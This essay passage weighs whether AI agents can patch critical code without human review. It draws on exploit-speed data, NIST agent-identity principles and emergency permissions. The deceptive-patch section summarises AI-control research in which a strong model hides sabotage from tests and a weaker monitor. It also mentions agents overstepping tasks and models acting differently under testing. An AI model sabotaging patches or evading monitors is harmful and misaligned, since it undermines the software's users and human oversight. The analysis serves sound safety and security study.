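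NIST has concentrated on identity. Its ten principles, set out in October in *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026), call for minimal, temporary and revocable access and for a record that the agent can't alter. According to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, they also separate what an agent is permitted to do from what it decides to try. NIST acknowledges that current technology doesn't fully meet every principle.

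NIST is more sceptical of human approval than the joint guidance. According to @IT, NIST warned in an August post that people who receive constant requests will start approving them by reflex. As an alternative, NIST describes having people approve a "flight plan" in advance, with the system stopping an agent that departs from it. Under a similar proposal from Ghanem, an agent could install a patch on a small group of machines without asking if the patch had passed fixed tests and the machines could return to the old version automatically. A person would still approve any generated code that affects logins or encryption, and only people could change the specification or switch off a safeguard. This seems a better use of scarce reviewers than having them approve everything, although it depends on how well the tests and the rollback work.

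US agencies issued two more documents in October 2026, both voluntary. One lists ten practices for handling incidents with rogue agents (Townsend, 2026, *US Agencies Detail Incident Response Practices for Rogue AI Agents*), and the other covers the sandboxes in which developers test AI models (Johnson, 2026, *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*). The joint guidance from May mostly treats write access as a single permission to keep narrow, so an operator still has to decide separately whether a patching agent may write to a side branch, merge into the main code, or publish a release.

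## Whether fast AI patching requires trustworthy AI

The government guidance on AI agents wants a person to approve any action that could do serious harm. The obvious complaint is that attackers won't wait for that person. If the complaint is right, the choice of which rights to give a patching system may depend on whether anyone can trust its goals. The argument goes like this:

1. Attackers with AI will exploit flaws faster than people can fix them.
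2. So critical code must be changed without a person checking each change.
3. Whoever can change critical code unchecked can weaken it unnoticed.
4. Automatic checks cannot tell a sound patch from one written to deceive them.

Therefore, patching at that speed is safe only if the system's goals can be trusted.

### How fast attackers exploit a published flaw

*Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026) tested how quickly Anthropic's models could turn a patch into an attack on machines that hadn't yet installed it. Claude Mythos Preview was given the patches for 18 flaws in Firefox's JavaScript engine. It wrote its first working exploit in under an hour and had exploits for eight of the flaws after about 12 hours. Without seeing any source code, it also wrote eight exploits that gave an ordinary user full control of a Windows machine, at an average cost of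 about $2,000.

Anthropic ran these tests on its own model, and the Firefox exploits attacked the engine running outside the full browser. A criminal also has to find victims and avoid detection. But attacks on real victims have been fast too. Eurasia Review's *AI Is Shrinking The World’s Cyber Defense Window* describes an attacker who started work four days after a security advisory for PaperCut, a program that manages printers, and broke into the first victim less than four hours later. The attacker eventually compromised at least 440 installations in 48 countries. In October 2026, attackers tried to exploit PHP2Shell, a set of flaws in PHP, within 19 minutes of its disclosure, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Security Teams Must Shift from Patching to Mitigation in the AI Era*. Amazon had detected an attempt four days before the disclosure.

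Published averages range from 80 days to less than zero, because they measure different things. The table draws on Garrity's *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (2026), Infosecurity Magazine's coverage of the Zero Day Clock (a public website that tracks exploitation), and two Help Net Security articles, *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* and *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (2026).

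| Who counted | What they measured | Earlier | Latest |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| VulnCheck | Median time from publication to known exploitation | 120 days (2025) | 80 days (first half of 2026) |
| Zero Day Clock | Average time from publication to confirmed exploitation | One week (2025) | One day (2026) |
| Mandiant, a Google security firm | Average time from patch to exploitation | 63 days (2018) | −7 days (2025), so attacks began before the patch |
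| Google | Share of newly disclosed flaws that anyone exploited | Not given | 0.23 percent (January to August 2026) |

The three measures of time leave out nearly all flaws, because most are never exploited. The Zero Day Clock's average may also exaggerate the change. If the clock groups flaws by publication date, its latest average leaves out the slow cases, such as flaws published in 2026 that will first be attacked a year or more later.

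Garrity makes the best case against the first premise. He counted about 200 flaws that attackers exploited within 31 days of publication in the first half of 2026. He considers this in line with 2024 and 2025, although the number of published flaws had risen sharply. Google, however, did find an increase, with 141 exploited flaws in eight months compared with 127 in all of 2025.

At August's rate of 10,740 disclosures a month, Google's 0.23 percent comes to about 25 exploited flaws a month worldwide. People could check 25 patches carefully if they knew which 25. Microsoft had rated 14 of the Windows flaws in the Anthropic test as less likely or unlikely to be exploited, and Mythos Preview could trigger 13 of them. Attackers may ignore all 13, but the ratings are a poor guide to which flaws a model can attack. So the first premise is true of a small share of flaws, and nobody can reliably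 identify them in advance.

### Whether checking patches causes the delay

In *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity*, Adkins, Evron and Schneier (2025) come closest to the second premise. They imagine "continuous discovery/continuous repair", in which software companies find and patch flaws automatically before the code goes into use. Later, organisations might run "self-healing" networks and patch their suppliers' software themselves. They call all this speculation and ask who would be liable for such patches and whether the patches would be correct.

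After its October run on the Linux kernel, OpenAI wrote that "automated patch generation is essential to secure software at the pace required", according to Cybernews' *OpenAI’s agent uncovers 1K Linux kernel flaws, saving millions of dollars*. This claim is only about writing patches. OpenAI's researchers still reviewed every patch before sending it, so the company's practice doesn't support the second premise.

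Much of the delay comes after a fix is approved. The Firefox fixes in the Anthropic test were public in Mozilla's repository for a median of 19 days before the release that contained them. Windows Autopatch, a Microsoft update service, takes seven days to offer a patch to 90 percent of a company's devices and forces a restart only on day 11. The median time for organisations to finish installing patches rose from 32 to 43 days, according to Verizon figures in The Costa Rica News' *AI Cuts the Time to Detect and Exploit Digital Vulnerabilities*.

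Suppose the libfolio maintainers take one day to write a patch, two to review it and five to release it, and a hospital takes 43 days to install it. Skipping the review shortens the total from 51 days to 49. For a cloud company that installs every merged change within an hour, two days of review would be most of the delay, so the second premise is strongest for companies like that.

In *LLMs and the kernel security process*, Kroah-Hartman accepts the first premise but keeps people in charge of merging. In slides he labels as personal opinion, he describes the usual cycle of disclosure and patching as "designed for a slower adversary" that no longer exists, and claims that the best models are still wrong a quarter of the time. The Linux kernel's security team has responded with changes that help people work faster without removing them: documenting what counts as an attack, asking reporters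 to include a first patch, and finding money for a full-time developer.

Posting as gregkh, he has also barred AI-generated patches from the kernel's staging drivers, an area for unfinished code, except for security fixes that the submitter has tested on the actual hardware. Other kernel maintainers accept more AI-generated code. According to LWN, a language model wrote all of one patch in the 6.15 release, including its description, and Sasha Levin reviewed the patch before submitting it under his own name.

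Hurried patching also carries risks. In November 2026, outages hit Microsoft, Apple, JPMorgan Chase and the US aviation regulator within about a week. *Bugmageddon?* (Hendrix and Faler, 2026) presents them as a sign that hurried patching is breaking things. The timing is consistent with that explanation but doesn't establish that patches caused each outage.

### Emergency rights

An operator could reserve faster procedures for the few flaws that attackers are already using. A June directive from the US cybersecurity agency CISA (2026) requires federal agencies to fix high-risk flaws quickly and lets them defer the rest. Its shortest deadline is three days, according to Garrity. That is enough time for a person to read a small patch, but probably not for a hospital to test it on every system.

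In the first hours of an attack, blocking it is more realistic than patching. Dick O'Brien, an analyst at the security firm Symantec, told a conference in November that organisations should measure how quickly they mitigate an attack instead of how quickly they patch. He described a break-in at a Dutch vulnerability research institute, where AI agents carried out much of the attack. The institute detected it after 19 minutes but didn't begin to respond for another 19 hours. Nobody can review, release and install a patch in 19 minutes. A defensive AI agent with standing permission to disconnect a server could have acted during the 19-hour delay, without write access to any code.

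The hospital could set up such a permission in advance. It would let an agent respond to attacks on libfolio by stopping the records software from opening outside scans for 24 hours, after which a person has to renew the block. The worst an agent can do with this right is cut doctors off from their letters for a day. That could harm a patient, so the hospital would need another way to receive urgent referrals. The signal that triggers the block also has to come from a source that strangers can't write to, or anyone could shut down the letters with a false report.

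Emergency rights granted to patching agents can easily become permanent. In *Defending Your Enterprise When AI Models Can Find Vulnerabilities Faster Than Ever*, deSouza (2026) expects AI eventually to make code harder to exploit than ever, and describes the present danger as a transition. If he is right, agents may need emergency rights for only a few years. But nobody will be able to say exactly when the transition ends, so each right should expire on a fixed date unless somebody renews it.

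### Changing the code and shipping it

Merging an unread patch into libfolio doesn't install it anywhere, so the project could let the agent merge at any hour and still have people review everything new before they sign the next release. If that release is days away, the review adds no delay. The third premise therefore applies to projects that release automatically, or whose maintainers would not properly review the code before a release.

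Projects can't lengthen the gap between merging a fix and releasing it to give reviewers more time, because attackers can read a public fix as soon as it is merged. Mythos Preview produced its first Firefox exploit within an hour of receiving the patch, while the release that fixed the flaw was still 18 days away. Projects therefore have good reason to release faster, and Mozilla has moved its small updates from monthly to roughly weekly.

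Speed also weakens later checks. The Linux distribution's maintainers might still notice a bad change in a libfolio release when they repackage the library, but they have less time to do so than they used to. The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes* describes a kernel flaw for which distributions had agreed to a five-day embargo. Other people found and published the same kind of flaw within hours, before any distribution had a patch ready. A distribution in that position will probably install the first fix that works.

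In such an emergency, an agent that may only propose changes can end up with almost as much authority as one that can merge them unchecked, because people under attack approve patches quickly. I expect a patch that arrives an hour after the first break-in to get much less scrutiny than the same patch would on an ordinary day. The third premise can therefore hold without anyone granting the agent new permissions.

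### Whether a check can catch a deceptive patch

A real patch to OpenSSL, the encryption library, shows how little the fourth premise requires. In 2006 a developer at Debian, a Linux distribution, removed code that a memory-checking tool had flagged. That code had supplied most of the randomness for encryption keys. Until Debian announced the mistake in May 2008, its version of OpenSSL could generate only about 32,000 different keys of each type and size, few enough for an attacker to try them all. The keys worked normally, so ordinary tests passed. The developer had made an honest mistake, and a patch written to deceive could be subtler.

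In *Provably Safe Systems* (2023), Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro argue that people can safely use code from a powerful AI they don't trust if the code comes with a proof they can check themselves, because no AI, however intelligent, can prove a false statement. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, sets out a broader scheme that needs a model of how the system's outputs affect the world, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that checks the outputs against both.

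For libfolio's memory rule, the world model is a description of how C programs run, and researchers already have good ones. The fourth premise is false for a property like this, provided the agent can't alter the rule. For the Debian patch, somebody would have needed to specify how unpredictable the keys must be and which sources of randomness to count on. That is possible, but a proof checker can't protect a project that hasn't thought to write such a specification.

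A different approach is to have a weaker model check the work of a stronger one. Greenblatt, Shlegeris and colleagues tested this in *AI Control* (2023). GPT-4 wrote solutions to programming problems and played a saboteur that hid errors the tests wouldn't catch. GPT-3.5, which the researchers assumed was too weak to plan a deception, rated how suspicious each solution looked or rewrote the suspicious ones. People inspected a limited number of solutions. These methods caught sabotage considerably better than simple baselines did.

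However, the weak checker may not understand the patches it checks. In the Anthropic test, Claude Opus 4.5 could turn only 2 of the 18 Firefox patches into a crash, whereas Mythos Preview managed 14. Much of a reviewer's job is working out what a patch changes, so a model old enough to seem safe might miss most of what matters. Nobody has also established how limited a model must be to be incapable of planning a deception.

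Maintainers can also restrict the form of unchecked patches. Suppose libfolio automatically accepts only patches that insert a test and return an existing error message if the test fails. A simple program can check that a patch has this form. Such a patch couldn't add the eight-byte exception to an existing check or open a new route into the server, unless the code that handles the error has a flaw of its own. It could still fail to stop the attack or reject good letters, as the defensive PHP patch rejected valid calls. It would be a reasonable stopgap until a person writes the proper fix, and maintainers would only need to trust the agent not to block good letters deliberately.

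### Whether good goals would be enough

Some writers think the alignment problem, getting AI systems to pursue the goals their developers intend, has to be solved first. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* (2022) argues that if an AI output were powerful enough to protect the world from other AI systems, people could not check it before using it. He was writing about systems far more capable than a patching tool. Checking a ten-line patch is much easier than checking the outputs he had in mind, but checking a million patches a year might not be.

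In an essay with Barath Raghavan, Schneier (2026) compares AI agents to genies. The essay opens with agents that went beyond their assigned tasks. A year earlier, Schneier and two others had imagined self-healing networks in another essay. The two views are compatible, but the newer one makes the doubts in the earlier essay harder to set aside.

Even if all four premises were true, the conclusion would need amending, because an agent with good goals can still misunderstand a file format or believe a stranger's forged comment. Patching critical code without checks would require an agent that has good goals, is competent, and is hard to fool. The operator would also need evidence of those goals when deciding what rights to grant. Current tests don't settle whether an agent's goals are good, particularly when models suspect they are being tested.

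### Waiting or granting access

Skipping review makes sense when

p × L > b × D

where p is the chance that an attack succeeds during the time the review would take, and L is the cost of that attack. On the other side, b is the chance that the patch does damage which the review would have prevented, and D is the cost of that damage.

About one in 431 ordinary flaws has ever been exploited. If one in ten of those attacks falls within a two-day review, which is probably an overestimate, then p, the chance of an attack during the review, is about 1 in 4,300. If L and D are equal, skipping the review is worthwhile only if the review would have prevented serious damage in fewer than one patch in 4,300. Given how often AI patches turn out wrong, I doubt that any current system is that reliable on critical code.

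If attackers are already at work, p might be 1 in 5. Skipping the review is then better unless the review would have stopped equally serious damage in at least one patch in five. A bad release reaches everyone who updates, though, while an attacker breaks into only some of them. If D is ten times L, the threshold falls to one patch in 50. All these numbers except the one in 431 are invented, but they illustrate why one rule for every patch would be a mistake.

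| Project | Danger of waiting | Danger of an unchecked merge | What could tip the decision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hobby project | The flaw may stay open for months | Usually small | How many other people's machines run it |
| Cryptography library | Attackers forge certificates or read private traffic | The same, for everyone who updates | Whether a proof covers the changed code |
| Power-grid controller | An attacker cuts the power | The patch cuts the power | Whether operators can isolate the controller |

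**A hobby project** might be a photo gallery plugin for WordPress, a program for running websites, maintained by someone with one free evening a month. Without an agent that can merge, a fix may wait until that evening. If 200 sites use the plugin, letting the agent merge and release is sensible. But content management systems such as WordPress accounted for a third of the exploited flaws VulnCheck added to its list in the first half of 2026, and many were in WordPress plugins. Some hobby projects, such as XZ Utils, are also widely used. If two million sites install the plugin's updates automatically, the agent can run code on two million servers, so the maintainer should at least keep the right to release.

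In a cryptography library, unpatched flaws and malicious patches are both severe dangers. Anthropic reports that Mythos Preview found a flaw in wolfSSL, a library on billions of devices, that would let an attacker forge certificates and run a convincing copy of a bank's website. That is a strong reason to fix such flaws fast, but a malicious patch could create the same opening. Cryptography also has better proofs than most software, and Firefox already uses some code with machine-checked proofs from the HACL* project. If a proof shows that a faster multiplication routine is correct, an agent could merge it. The rules for accepting certificates are harder to specify, so I would want two people to read any change to them, even during an attack.

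The case for fast patching is weakest for the power-grid controller, though an attack on it could do the most harm. Xiao and colleagues list industrial control systems among the machines most exposed to fast exploits because they often have fixed maintenance windows and firmware that only the vendor can change. An agent may merge a patch in a minute, but operators may have to wait months to install it. Until then, they can reduce the danger by cutting off remote access. Eurasia Review reports that attackers reached exposed refrigeration controllers at roughly 700 French supermarkets. If engineers need the remote connection to keep the grid running, they can't safely isolate the controller, and waiting becomes much more dangerous. Even then, they should test the patch on a spare controller first, because a faulty patch could itself cause a blackout.
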